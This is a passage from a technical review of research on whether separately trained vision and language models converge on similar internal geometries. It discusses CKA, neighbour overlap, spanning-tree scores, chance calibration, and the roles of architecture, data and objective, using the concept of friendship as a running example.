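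So anyone whose latent explains the connection between the batches can work out the majority side, but the guarantee doesn't determine how they store it. Bob could record the bias as a percentage with its two digits reversed, so that 69 becomes 96 and 70 becomes 07. This loses no information, but it puts two nearly identical coins far apart. Similarly, every model could contain a natural latent for friendship, but with different neighbours in each model.

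The theorems assume that the two agents make identical predictions, which real models do not. They tolerate small errors in mediation and redundancy, but not always small differences in predictions. It is also unclear how widely they apply. The pair announced a proof that whenever a looser kind of natural latent exists, one that the observations determine only up to some randomness, a latent of the stricter kind exists too. They later withdrew the proof because of a fatal flaw, and the question is still open. The theorems for the stricter kind do not rely on it.

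It isn't obvious that friendship is a natural latent of anything. Suppose the two observations are how Ana and Ben behave in March and in October. Redundancy requires that each month alone reveal whether they are friends, which a busy month may not. Mediation requires that friendship explain everything the two months have in common. But if Ana and Ben share an office, their lunches in March predict their lunches in October whether or not they like each other. Bob's latent would have to include the office to satisfy mediation, and if Alice's latent is friendship alone, it would not be natural over these observations. Observations from different settings, such as a holiday and a hospital stay, might work better because they have less in common apart from the friendship.

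## Measurements of similarity between trained models

Trained models seldom meet the conditions of these theorems exactly, so researchers have to measure how similar their geometries are. Since 2024 they have mostly used Laakso and Cottrell's approach of comparing how two models arrange the same $n$ items, such as photographs for a vision model and the matching captions for a language model. Most of the debate has been about two scores, mutual nearest-neighbour overlap and CKA, and how much of each is due to chance.

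### Two scores and the first result

Let $N_A(i)$ be the set of the $k$ items closest to item $i$ in model A, and $N_B(i)$ the corresponding set in model B. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is then

$$\mathrm{overlap}_k(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

Suppose $k=3$ and the nearest neighbours of friendship are trust, affection and kinship in one model, and trust, kinship and marriage in another. Two of the three match, so friendship contributes ⅔ to the average.

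To compute CKA, one first subtracts each model's average vector from all its vectors, so that the cloud of points is centred on zero, and then computes the table $\bar K$ of inner products between all pairs of items. The score is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B) = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\bar K_A(i,j)\,\bar K_B(i,j)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\bar K_A(i,j)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\bar K_B(i,j)^2}},$$

which is the cosine between the two tables, read as two long lists of numbers. In the example of friendship, kinship and rivalry, model A has a CKA of 1 with its rotated and enlarged copy B, but 0.96 with C and 0.49 with D, which stretch or squeeze one axis. Large entries count most in the sums, so the score mainly reflects the directions in which the items differ most.

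Huh and colleagues mostly measured the overlap between nearest neighbours, with $k=10$, on 1,024 pairs of images and captions from Wikipedia. They compared every layer of a language model with every layer of a vision model and kept the highest score. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models, and they took this as evidence of convergence. With CKA they found only a very weak trend.

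The overlap itself was low. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison for DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA-3B, a language model with three billion parameters, and got a score of 0.135, so on average the two models shared between one and two of an item's ten nearest neighbours. The case for convergence depended on scores rising with model size, so the later studies examine what else could cause that rise.

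### How much agreement comes from chance

Neither score is zero for two unrelated models. If an item's neighbours in model B are unrelated to its neighbours in model A, each of the other $n-1$ items has a $k/(n-1)$ chance of being among its $k$ neighbours in B, so the expected overlap is also $k/(n-1)$. With ten neighbours and 1,024 items, that is 10/1,023, or just under 0.01, however many neurons the models have.

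For CKA the number of neurons matters a great deal. The diagonal of each table holds every item's inner product with itself, which cannot be negative, so the two diagonals always agree to some extent. Random vectors with many coordinates are also nearly perpendicular, which makes the rest of each table small by comparison. The tables of two wide models can therefore look alike even if the models share nothing. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* shows that the chance level of CKA is of order $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. Shi and colleagues give the exact average over all random pairings of the items:

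$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}] = \frac{\sqrt{r_A\, r_B}}{n-1}, \qquad r = \frac{\big(\sum_i \bar K(i,i)\big)^2}{\sum_{i,j}\bar K(i,j)^2}.$$

The quantity $r$ is the effective dimension. If the points spread equally in 50 directions and not at all in the others, $r$ is 50.

| Number of items | Overlap, $k=10$ | CKA, effective dimension 50 | CKA, effective dimension 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.0098 | 0.049 | 0.49 |
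| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00005 | 0.0005 |

In the models that Gröger and colleagues compared, the ratio of dimensions to items ranged from 0.19 to 8. For pure noise, the formula gives a chance level of about 0.16 at the lowest ratio and 0.89 at the highest. Real activations concentrate in fewer directions, so their chance levels are lower, but a wider model can still score higher without being any more similar to the model it is compared with.

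Depth adds a second distortion. A model with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 pairs of layers, and the highest of 768 scores will usually exceed the average even if all are noise. Gröger and colleagues simulated models whose layers were independent random numbers. The highest CKA score rose steadily as the number of layers increased from 2 to 128.

Their remedy, null calibration, estimates the chance level for each pair of models directly:

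1. Compute the score on the correctly paired items.
2. Shuffle the items of one model, so that each photograph gets the wrong caption, and compute the score again. Repeat this, say, 200 times.
3. Sort all 201 scores from lowest to highest. The threshold $c$ is the 191st, which an unrelated pair of models would exceed at most 5 per cent of the time.
4. Rescale the score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1:

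$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - c}{1 - c},\ 0\right).$$

If the score is a maximum over layers, the calibration applies each shuffle to all of the model's layers and takes the maximum again, so that the threshold accounts for the advantage of having many layers to choose from. Calibration can reverse a trend. For example, a small model with a raw score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.20 has a calibrated score of 0.25, while a large model with a raw score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50 has a calibrated score of 0.20. Calibration removes only chance agreement, not the agreement that even untrained networks may show because they process the same inputs.

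Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs, comparing each of 12 language models with each of 17 vision models, which gave 204 pairs of models. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For a score based on how closely one set of vectors can be rotated onto the other, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. A variant of CKA that counts only very close pairs of items showed no similarity after calibration, so the models seemed to agree on which items are neighbours but not on how near they are. Gröger and colleagues found the same contrast when they compared representations of videos and text, provided that the video model was large enough.

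These results led them to propose the Aristotelian hypothesis, which they regard as a refinement of the Platonic one, since models that agreed on the whole geometry would also agree on neighbours. Their evidence against global convergence is weaker than their evidence for local convergence. A correlation of 0.45 is much lower than 0.86 but still positive, and we have no independent standard for how much similarity would count as convergence.

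### Coarse agreement and fine agreement

With 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbours of an item are about one per cent of the collection, and some may be there only because nothing closer is available. Koepke and colleagues therefore kept the original 1,024 pairs as queries but looked for neighbours among a million pairs from Wikipedia, and then among 15 million from the wider web. Given a captioned photograph of a car, a vision model can now find another car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so the two models can have different neighbours that are both good.

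The overlap between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA-3B fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with ten neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with one. Overlaps between models for the same kind of data stayed much higher. For example, they were still between 0.35 and 0.62 for two sizes of OpenLLaMA and for DINOv2 paired with the image half of CLIP (which learns from matched images and captions). When the number of neighbours, $k$, was kept at one per cent of the items as the collection grew, the overlap between vision and language hardly changed.

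An overlap of 0.008 is still far above chance, which is less than one in a million for a collection of that size. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, whereas models that agree on the nearest one per cent of items but hardly at all on the nearest ten share only coarse structure. They say the same of the local agreement that survived null calibration, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about one per cent. In the collection of a million pairs, the link with language-model ability likewise disappears at $k=10$ and returns when $k$ is one per cent of the collection.

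The trend has also weakened for newer models. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original test on the 1,024 pairs with 55 language models, and looked at those that beat Llama-3-70B, the strongest model in the 2024 study, on at least one benchmark. When they measured ability with tests of reasoning and knowledge, overlap with DINOv2 levelled off. A line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' overlap less accurately than the newer models' average did. The line still had some predictive value when they measured ability by text prediction or common-sense questions, but recent models already score close to the maximum on such tests.

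Short captions could be the cause, since they leave out most of what a photograph shows. To test this, the same team had Google's Gemini model write captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes. They used CKA and representational similarity analysis (RSA), which resembles Laakso and Cottrell's correlation of distances but uses only the order of the distances. The similarity between vision and language models rose with caption length until captions reached 100 to 250 words. At that length, it was 83 to 92 per cent of the similarity between different vision models in CKA, but only 51 to 58 per cent in RSA. RSA was 0.75 when the team kept only the three strongest directions of variation in each model, and 0.55 when they included all the directions.

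Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models agree on broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. The ImageNet results support the claim about details less clearly than the neighbour results do. Within single classes, RSA scores between vision and language models were 77 to 85 per cent of those between vision models. For class averages, the score was 0.79, which is 84 per cent of the 0.94 between the least similar pair of vision models. These percentages use different reference levels, so they are only roughly comparable, but they do not show that vision and language models differ more within classes than across class averages.

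According to Shi and colleagues, the fall in overlap comes at least partly from the measure. As a collection grows, an item's tenth neighbour moves closer to it, so using a fixed number of neighbours, $k$, compares the models at shorter and shorter distances. They tested this on collections of 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs. At $k=10$, the median overlap for pairs of a vision model and a language model fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the collection grew. The overlap expected by chance fell faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so the median rose from about twice the chance level to about 14 times it. The medians at $k=100$ were within 4 per cent of those at $k=10$ when the neighbours made up the same share of the collection.

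The two studies disagree less than this suggests, because Koepke and colleagues also say that a fixed $k$ tests finer detail in a larger collection. Both found that the drop in overlap depends on the models compared. In Shi and colleagues' tests, overlap fell more slowly between two vision models than between a vision model and a language model. It barely fell between copies of a small language model, Pythia-410M, that differed only in their random starting point. Vision and language models therefore differ in fine detail, which the small collections of the earlier studies could not have shown.

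### Neighbours, spanning trees and distances

Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. A contrast between the two could therefore come from either difference. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, separate them with a global score that ignores distances. It uses minimum spanning trees. A spanning tree connects all $n$ items with $n-1$ links, and the minimum one has the smallest total length. If $T_A$ and $T_B$ are the sets of links in two models, the score is

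$$\frac{|T_A \cap T_B|}{n-1}.$$

In model A of the earlier example, with trust included, the tree links friendship to trust, trust to kinship and kinship to rivalry. Model C has the same three links, so the score is 1, even though the ratio of the longest link to the shortest is 2.8 in A and 6.3 in C.

To bring distances back in gradually, You and colleagues gave each shared link or pair of neighbours a weight that falls as the two models disagree about its length:

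$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_A - \log D_B|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the distances after each model's typical large distance has become 1. A smaller $\tau$ is stricter. If two lengths differ by 10 per cent, the weight is 0.91 at $\tau=1$, 0.39 at $\tau=0.1$ and practically zero at $\tau=0.01$.

They used the same 204 pairs of models and the same null calibration, with 500 shuffles. Both unweighted scores exceeded chance in every pair and generally rose with model size. The next table shows the average share of each score that remained once distances had to agree.

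| Strictness $\tau$ | Neighbour overlap | Spanning-tree overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores had to fall as $\tau$ got smaller, because a stricter weight penalises the same mismatch more. More tellingly, their rise with model size also flattened, for both neighbours and trees. Local and global scores differed clearly only at the strictest settings. At $\tau=0.0001$, 89.7 per cent of pairs still exceeded chance on neighbours, compared with 40.2 per cent on trees. Scores declined similarly with another distance measure, based on how the points spread around each item, and in a comparison of videos with text. You et al. conclude that relations converge both locally and globally, but that distances converge much less.

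Their figures also suggest that the distances do not differ greatly. If every shared link differed in length by about 17 to 20 per cent, the scores would keep roughly the shares shown in the table's first row. Strict settings such as $\tau=0.01$ require agreement to within about one per cent, which few would expect from separately trained models.

Shi and colleagues question whether the tree score is global. If no two distances are equal, a minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. In model A these links make up the entire tree, because trust is the nearest neighbour of both friendship and kinship, and kinship is the nearest neighbour of rivalry. In 136 pairs of trained vision and language models, nearest-neighbour links made up about 88 per cent of the shared links. The tree score and the neighbour score also had a rank correlation of 0.968 in the 204 pairs studied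 by You and colleagues, as one would expect if both measured much the same thing.

The 88 per cent is less damaging than it seems, because nearest-neighbour links already make up 84 to 85 per cent of each model's tree. The remaining links, which join separate groups of neighbours, are a better test of shared structure. At middle layers, 93 per cent of model pairs shared more of these links than expected by chance, and at the last layer all pairs did. This is good evidence that models share some structure beyond nearest neighbours, but Shi and colleagues found no clear sign that larger models share more of these links.

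### Which criterion, and at which layer

Shi and colleagues propose ordering the criteria by strength, which makes much of the dispute easier to follow. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models that meets the first must also meet the second.

| What must match in the two models | Score that depends on it |
|---|---|
| All distances | None of the scores above |
| All distances, up to one change of scale | CKA |
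| The order of all distances, from shortest to longest | RSA |
| The $k$ nearest neighbours of each item | Neighbour overlap |
| The links of the minimum spanning tree | Spanning-tree overlap |

An exact match in the first, second or third row guarantees a match in every row below it. The last two rows are independent of each other, so models can have the same neighbours and different trees, or the reverse. Huh and colleagues argue that idealised learners would agree on all distances, but their main evidence concerns neighbours. Their claim is much stronger than this evidence, because two models can pass the neighbour test without having the distances that the argument predicts.

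This ordering cannot settle every disagreement, because the scores also depend on which layers are compared and how the vectors are prepared. Shi and colleagues show that the choice of layers may explain why the CKA trend disappeared in Gröger and colleagues' study. When calibration is applied to the highest score over all pairs of layers, the threshold stays close to the chance level of the pair with the largest effective dimension, which may not be the pair with the highest score. If that chance level rises with model size at least as fast as the highest score does, calibration can remove or reverse the trend. Neighbour overlap does not have this problem, because its chance level is the same for every layer.

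They checked four families of language models. The trend in the table is the rank correlation between a language model's size and its highest CKA with a vision model, averaged over the vision models.

| Family | Parameters | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
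| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In the first three families, the chance level grew at least as fast as the score. In Pythia, the score grew faster, and the trend remained. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers from the middle or end of each model, the trend in calibrated CKA kept the same sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

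This is a fair objection to one argument against global convergence, but it is not a strong case for convergence. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a trend to be statistically significant. The order of the two steps also does not explain everything, because for LLaMA-1, calibrating every pair of layers before taking the maximum reversed the trend too, contrary to what had been predicted.

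The preparation of the vectors had an even larger effect. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme values before scaling every vector to the same length. With clipping, BLOOMZ models showed rising similarity at middle layers, with trends of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap after subtracting the chance level. Without clipping, the trends were −1.00 and −0.92. A few very large coordinates can dominate a vector's length, which is a reason to clip them. But the neighbour trend, which had survived every other correction, also depends on this clipping, which most summaries of the hypothesis do not mention.

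### Shared attributes as an explanation

Gröger and colleagues leave open why models should agree on neighbours and not on the wider geometry. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation based on the linear representation hypothesis. They suppose that every item has a small number of attributes, much as in Xiong's lattice, and that a model's vector for an item $X$ is

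$$f(X) = A\,\big(Z(X)\odot M(X)\big) + \eta.$$

Here $Z(X)$ is a list of ones and zeros that records which attributes the item has, and $M(X)$ measures how strongly the model expresses each of them. The symbol $\odot$ means the two lists are multiplied entry by entry. The columns of the matrix $A$ are the model's directions for the attributes, and $\eta$ is noise. Only $Z$ is the same in every model.

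If friendship and kinship are both mutual and affectionate, one model may give more weight to affection and another to mutuality. This changes the distance between the two concepts, but their shared attributes will still tend to keep them near each other in both models. Bangachev and colleagues prove a version of this for models with little noise and nearly perpendicular attribute directions. Items that share enough attributes must have similar vectors, and items with similar enough vectors must share some attributes. Because there is a gap between these two thresholds, the proof does not determine an item's exact nearest neighbours. It therefore supports agreement between models on coarse neighbourhoods better than on fine ones.

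To look for the shared attributes, they trained a sparse autoencoder on each model. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set, here 32 to 128 out of 16,384. They compared 30 sets of representations from language models, text and image encoders, and models trained on both, using random samples of 1,000 photographs with captions. For each pair, they measured how much the neighbours of the rewritten vectors overlapped. The overlap was usually higher than with the original vectors, especially between a vision model and a text model. The exceptions were mostly pairs of models for the same kind of data.

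The explanation predicts that result, but so do others. An autoencoder that keeps only the strongest components may raise agreement just by discarding noise, whether or not the components correspond to attributes. In a second, more specific test, Bangachev and colleagues searched for the best one-to-one matching between the learned directions of two models, based on which items activated them. The match was thousands of standard deviations better than for shuffled items, which rules out chance but does not show how many of the directions match closely.

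In the same work, subtracting each model's average vector from all its vectors raised the overlap in every pair of models. Overlap between language models and text encoders, measured in sliding groups of 500 words, was also higher for common English words than for rarer ones. The drop was roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{f}$, where $f$ is the frequency of the words, just as the error of an average shrinks as the sample grows. The pattern held for nouns alone and for words that are a single token in every model. By this measure, models should agree better on "friendship" than on a rare near-synonym such as "amity", simply because "friendship" appears more often in their training data.

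### What a score says about friendship

All of these scores require a model's activation vectors, so outside researchers can compute them only for models whose weights are public. Gröger et al. and You et al. test the same set of BLOOMZ, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA models, most from 2023. The vision models include DINOv2, CLIP and networks trained on ImageNet. Shi et al. add Pythia, and Koepke et al. add several dozen newer language models, some stronger than Llama-3-70B. Bangachev et al. used no model with more than four billion parameters, and they note that the largest current models have more than a trillion. The levelling-off among recent models is a reason not to extend the older trends to the largest ones.

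Neighbour overlap has a separate term for each item, so a researcher can look at the term for friendship alone instead of an average over a thousand photographs, which reveals little about friendship. With 1,024 items and ten neighbours each, two unrelated models would share at least one neighbour of friendship about 9 per cent of the time, and two or more about 0.4 per cent of the time. Three shared neighbours would be good evidence that the models represent friendship somewhat similarly. CKA has no separate term for each item, because it sums over all pairs of items before dividing.

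How closely two models agree on friendship depends heavily on the other items in the collection. If the list contained ten words for social bonds and a thousand for tools and animals, nearly any two language models would agree on the neighbours of friendship, but this would show only that both separate social bonds from tools and animals. A useful list would have to include companionship, camaraderie, alliance, rapport and many other close alternatives. Agreement between vision and language models was weakest in collections with many such alternatives. Pairs of language models did much better in the larger collections, so they are a more promising place to look for a shared concept of friendship.

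Even if models agreed completely on a concept's neighbours, that would not be enough to define it. Friendship and companionship could have the same ten neighbours in every model, so the list would not distinguish them. Telling them apart would require either distances, on which models agree less, or additional items that are close to only one of them, such as "chaperone" for companionship or "confidant" for friendship.

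## How far architecture, training data and objective shape the geometry

Two language models may represent friendship in nearly the same place only because they were built in similar ways. Most language models are transformers trained to predict the next token on much the same web pages. If a different architecture, training set or objective would have moved friendship, the geometry reflects how people built the models rather than what friendship is. Ruling this out requires models that differ in all three respects but still match each other more closely than untrained networks do.

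The best evidence comes from experiments that retrain a model and change one factor at a time. Training is expensive, so most researchers compare existing models, which differ in several factors at once. For example, a laboratory with an unusual architecture often has its own data and objective as well.

### Architecture and untrained networks

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness to language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. For the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters, they also tested versions with random weights. The average CKA between models was 0.864 for the untrained versions and 0.612 for the trained ones. Neighbour overlap was also higher among the untrained versions, at 0.592 against 0.435. Usama and Chang conclude that architecture makes models similar at the start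 and that learning makes them less similar, which is the opposite of what the platonic hypothesis predicts.

Untrained networks can agree simply because texts share words. Suppose a network gives each word a random vector and roughly averages these vectors at the end of a text. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so the inner product of two averages depends mostly on how many words the texts share. "Ana trusts Ben" and "Ana trusts Cleo" share two words out of three, so their cosine is about ⅔ in every such network. The 800 problems came from four tests with different formats, so counting shared words would partly sort them by test. Usama and Chang did not check this explanation. If it is right, training may replace agreement based on shared words with a deeper kind that scores lower.

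The CKA scores have no correction for chance, which matters with 800 problems and thousands of neurons. Chance cannot explain the neighbour overlap, though, because two unrelated models would share less than one per cent of their five nearest neighbours. It is also unclear which layers the 0.612 describes. Usama and Chang report 0.944 for the middle layers of trained models, 0.875 for layers before the one where a probe can first predict whether the model will answer correctly, and 0.274 for the layers after it. Training may therefore make models diverge mainly in the layers that prepare their output.

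The starting vectors had a CKA of 0.000, perhaps because every prompt ended with the same token. That token's starting vector would be identical for all 800 problems, so centring would leave nothing to compare. Usama and Chang attribute the score to the models' different vocabularies, which seems less likely because even unrelated vectors score above zero.

They also found that models were more similar on problems most of them failed (0.897) than on problems most of them solved (0.830), which is more troubling for anyone who takes agreement as a sign of truth. The same pattern appeared in science and truthfulness, and barely in common sense, but mathematics showed the reverse. Two models could therefore agree about a false friendship because both missed the same clue.

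### Training data

The effects of architecture and training data are easier to separate in models of molecules and materials, because researchers have trained the same architecture on different data and different architectures on the same data. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compared 59 such models, some of which take chemical formulas as text and others the positions of atoms. On materials like those in the training data, models with the same training set had more similar representations than models with the same architecture. For example, the eSEN model trained on the OMat24 dataset was closer to a model with a different architecture, EquiformerV2, trained on the same dataset than to an eSEN model trained on another dataset.

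Edamadaka and colleagues also found that the better models were at predicting the energy of materials in OMat24, the more similar they were to the best model, UMA Medium. Shared data could explain part of this, because UMA Medium was trained on OMat24, and other models trained on it would be expected to make smaller errors on it and to resemble UMA Medium. The same trend among models that differ mainly in size is better evidence of convergence. The MACE-OFF models predicted the energies of small molecules well but were not very similar to the other good models, so good performance did not require the common geometry.

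On large molecules unlike most of the training data, the pattern reversed, and models grouped by architecture. Nearly all made large errors, yet they represented almost the same information. Edamadaka and colleagues interpret this as a collapse onto a representation that leaves out important chemical features. High agreement can therefore mean that the models' representations all omit what distinguishes the inputs. The same could happen in a test of the concept of friendship that used very unusual stories.

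### Deriving a geometry from word counts

For some concepts, one can work out the geometry from the text without running a neural network. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) starts from word embeddings, simple models that give each word one fixed vector based on the words that occur near it. Such a model approximately factorises a table of the pointwise mutual information between words, the same measure of co-occurrence that Huh and colleagues use in their argument about images and text. Karkada and colleagues noticed that for calendar months, each entry in the table depends almost entirely on the interval between the two months, so January and March have about the same entry as June and August.

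The four seasons make a smaller example, with invented numbers. Let each season have an entry of 3 with itself, 1 with the seasons next to it and 0 with the opposite one:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 3&1&0&1\\ 1&3&1&0\\ 0&1&3&1\\ 1&0&1&3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The model needs four vectors whose inner products reproduce this table. Apart from a coordinate that all four seasons share, which centring removes, one solution is

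| Season | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1.22 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Spring | 0 | 1.22 | −0.5 |
| Summer | −1.22 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | 0 | −1.22 | −0.5 |

The first two coordinates place the seasons in order around a circle, and the third adds a smaller oscillation. Every other exact solution is a rotation or reflection of this one. Karkada and colleagues prove that, in general, the coordinates are sines and cosines of the position in the cycle. For historical years, which do not wrap around, they derive an open curve. They find the predicted shapes in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models, although the proofs cover only word embeddings.

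They then deleted every entry that paired two months from the Wikipedia table and computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order (the analysis left out "May"). Many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", depend on the time of year, and their links to the months are enough to restore the circle. A few strongly seasonal words were enough, but number words were not.

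Very different models recover the same circle of months, which weakens the objection from architecture. The geometry still depends on the training data, but on the pattern of word use rather than on any particular document. A model trained only on Australian texts would presumably have the same circle, but with December near "beach" instead of "ski". The geometry within a group of concepts can thus survive a change of data that alters how the group relates to everything else.

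The theory covers only concepts that vary continuously, and friendship has no obvious coordinate like the time of year. Still, the deletion experiment suggests that friendship and trust could stay close even if one removed every sentence that mentions both, because words such as "secret", "loyal" and "betray" occur with each of them.

### Objectives and unshared information

The effect of the objective is harder to isolate in existing models. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2024) computed CKA for every pair of 64 vision models on each of 23 image collections, then checked whether pairs that were relatively similar on one collection were also relatively similar on another. The average correlation between collections was 0.756. It was highest among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, and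 lowest when a model trained on labels was paired with one trained on images and captions. Architecture and size affected the correlation less than the objective did.

These results concern how stable the similarities are, not how high they are. Models trained on captions were the most similar to one another, even though self-supervised models were the most consistent. Ciernik and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of the objective from that of the data, because only caption-trained models used the largest datasets and every model trained on ImageNet-21k learned from labels.

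They also found that the link between performance and similarity depends on the test images. On collections from a single domain, such as flowers, models with similar accuracy tended to have similar representations. On ImageNet, many pairs of models were accurate but had dissimilar representations. In the same way, two language models might have similar representations of school friendships but different ones of wartime comradeship, so a similarity score from one set of passages would not show whether they represent friendship in general the same way.

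Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, had more control because they made their own data. Each example had some features that two networks both received and others that only one received. The label always depended on the same number of features, but they varied how many of these were unshared. They trained the networks separately and compared their representations with CKA. The highest similarity that any pair reached fell as more of the label's features were unshared.

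Both inputs always contained the shared features, and only the task's need for them changed. Networks may therefore fail to converge on features present in both their inputs if their tasks make little use of them. In a second experiment, deleting letters from captions and adding noise to photographs lowered the similarity between language and vision models. This is weaker evidence because the experiment degraded the test inputs of trained models rather than changing their training.

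### The same behaviour from different internals

Two networks that behave alike may work differently inside, even with the same data and objective. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) raises a version of this concern, called the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, ordinary training tends to split what should be one function into redundant pieces (fracture) and to mix functions that should be independent (entanglement).

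For example, one model might have a single representation of the rule that friends keep secrets, while another has separate versions for school, work and war. Both could answer every question about secrets correctly. If a researcher altered the rule inside the first model, all its answers about secrets would change. The same edit in the second might change only the answers about work, and perhaps some about family. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes how two representations can produce the same observed behaviour but respond differently to intervention.

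The hypothesis describes a tendency, so it does not rule out convergence in particular cases, but it implies that similar behaviour is poor evidence of a common geometry and that a high similarity score is poor evidence of a common mechanism. Usama and Chang tried to test the second point. They trained a linear probe to predict from one model's activations whether it would answer correctly, then applied the probe to other models. It was right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 62.9 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the probe relied on changed only 1.5 to 5.5 per cent of answers. Because the probe found so little shared information, this small effect is almost no evidence about whether models use the rest of what they share.

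### What recurs in 162 vision models

A single similarity score can hide which parts of a geometry recur across models. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) examined the parts separately in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. For each of 162 vision models, they computed the similarities among 22,248 photographs of objects and approximated the resulting table with 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a score of zero or more, and the scores may be high for animals, food or a certain colour. The researchers matched each dimension with a counterpart in every other model. The dimension's universality score is the average quality of these matches, corrected for chance.

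The highest score was 0.54, compared with about 0.84 for repeated analyses of the same model. Human raters found no common theme in 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4 per cent of the most universal ones. The most universal dimensions mostly grouped photographs by kind of object. Universal dimensions did not account for more of a model's similarity table than the others did, so much of each geometry is specific to one model. A model's average universality was unrelated to its size or its accuracy on ImageNet, although the platonic hypothesis predicts that better models converge.

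Mahner and colleagues then looked for groups of models that differed mainly in one respect. In the table, ω² is roughly the share of the variation in universality that this difference explains, and *g* is the gap between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations.

| What differs | What the models share | Models | Effect | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Training on ImageNet labels | 64 | ω² = 0.07 | No |
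| Task, from removing noise to naming objects | Architecture and images | 23 | ω² = 0.60 | Yes |
| Contrastive or other self-supervised training | Architecture and images | 10 | *g* = 1.76 | No |
| Images alone, captions, or both objectives | Type of architecture and data | 9 | ω² = 0.38 | No |
| Smaller or larger version of ImageNet | Architecture family | 12 | *g* = −0.18 | No |

They conclude that no single factor accounts for universality. This describes the whole collection reasonably well, but the table does not show that the factors have no effect. Groups of nine or ten models are too small to rule out large differences, and the gap for contrastive training is large. In the second row, where architecture and images were the same, the task explained more than half of the variation, and models trained to classify objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions.

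The evidence on training data is also mixed. Seven models with the same architecture and objective, trained on different collections of captioned web images, had unusually similar universality scores. But those collections come from the same kind of source and may overlap a good deal. Larger differences in data had a clear effect. A model trained only on faces scored 0.056, while models trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106.

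Mahner and colleagues found that untrained networks scored near zero on a measure of how often a dimension recurs in trained models. This is compatible with the findings of Usama and Chang, who compared untrained networks with one another, because untrained networks could all group inputs in the same shallow way and still share almost nothing with trained ones. For vision models, at least, the dimensions that recur come from learning.

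Models with more universal dimensions were also better at predicting the activity of neurons in macaques (a correlation of 0.74) and people's judgements of which of three objects was the odd one out (0.76). Macaques don't learn from captions, so shared training data cannot easily explain the first result, but their eyes are much like ours and the photographs show everyday objects that people chose. Training models further on human similarity judgements raised universality in eight cases out of nine. This is equally consistent with models converging on the structure of the visible world and with models converging on a human way of sorting it.

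### Galaxies as an outside check

Astronomy provides a reference that does not depend on how people sort everyday objects. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) tested eleven families of existing models on images of galaxies. Astronomers have estimated each galaxy's redshift (a guide to its distance), stellar mass and rate of star formation relative to its mass. If models converge on reality, those whose vectors best predict these quantities should also represent galaxies in the most similar ways.

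Neighbour overlap showed the trend within families, between families and between images of the same galaxies from different telescopes, all after calibration for chance. CKA showed almost no such trend. In an earlier abstract of the same work, Duraphe, Smith and colleagues reported only neighbour overlap and claimed convergence without limiting the claim to that measure. As a further check, Borrell and colleagues took 21 pairs of models and removed the directions that predict the three quantities. Both similarity scores fell in every pair, but removing random directions did not lower them.

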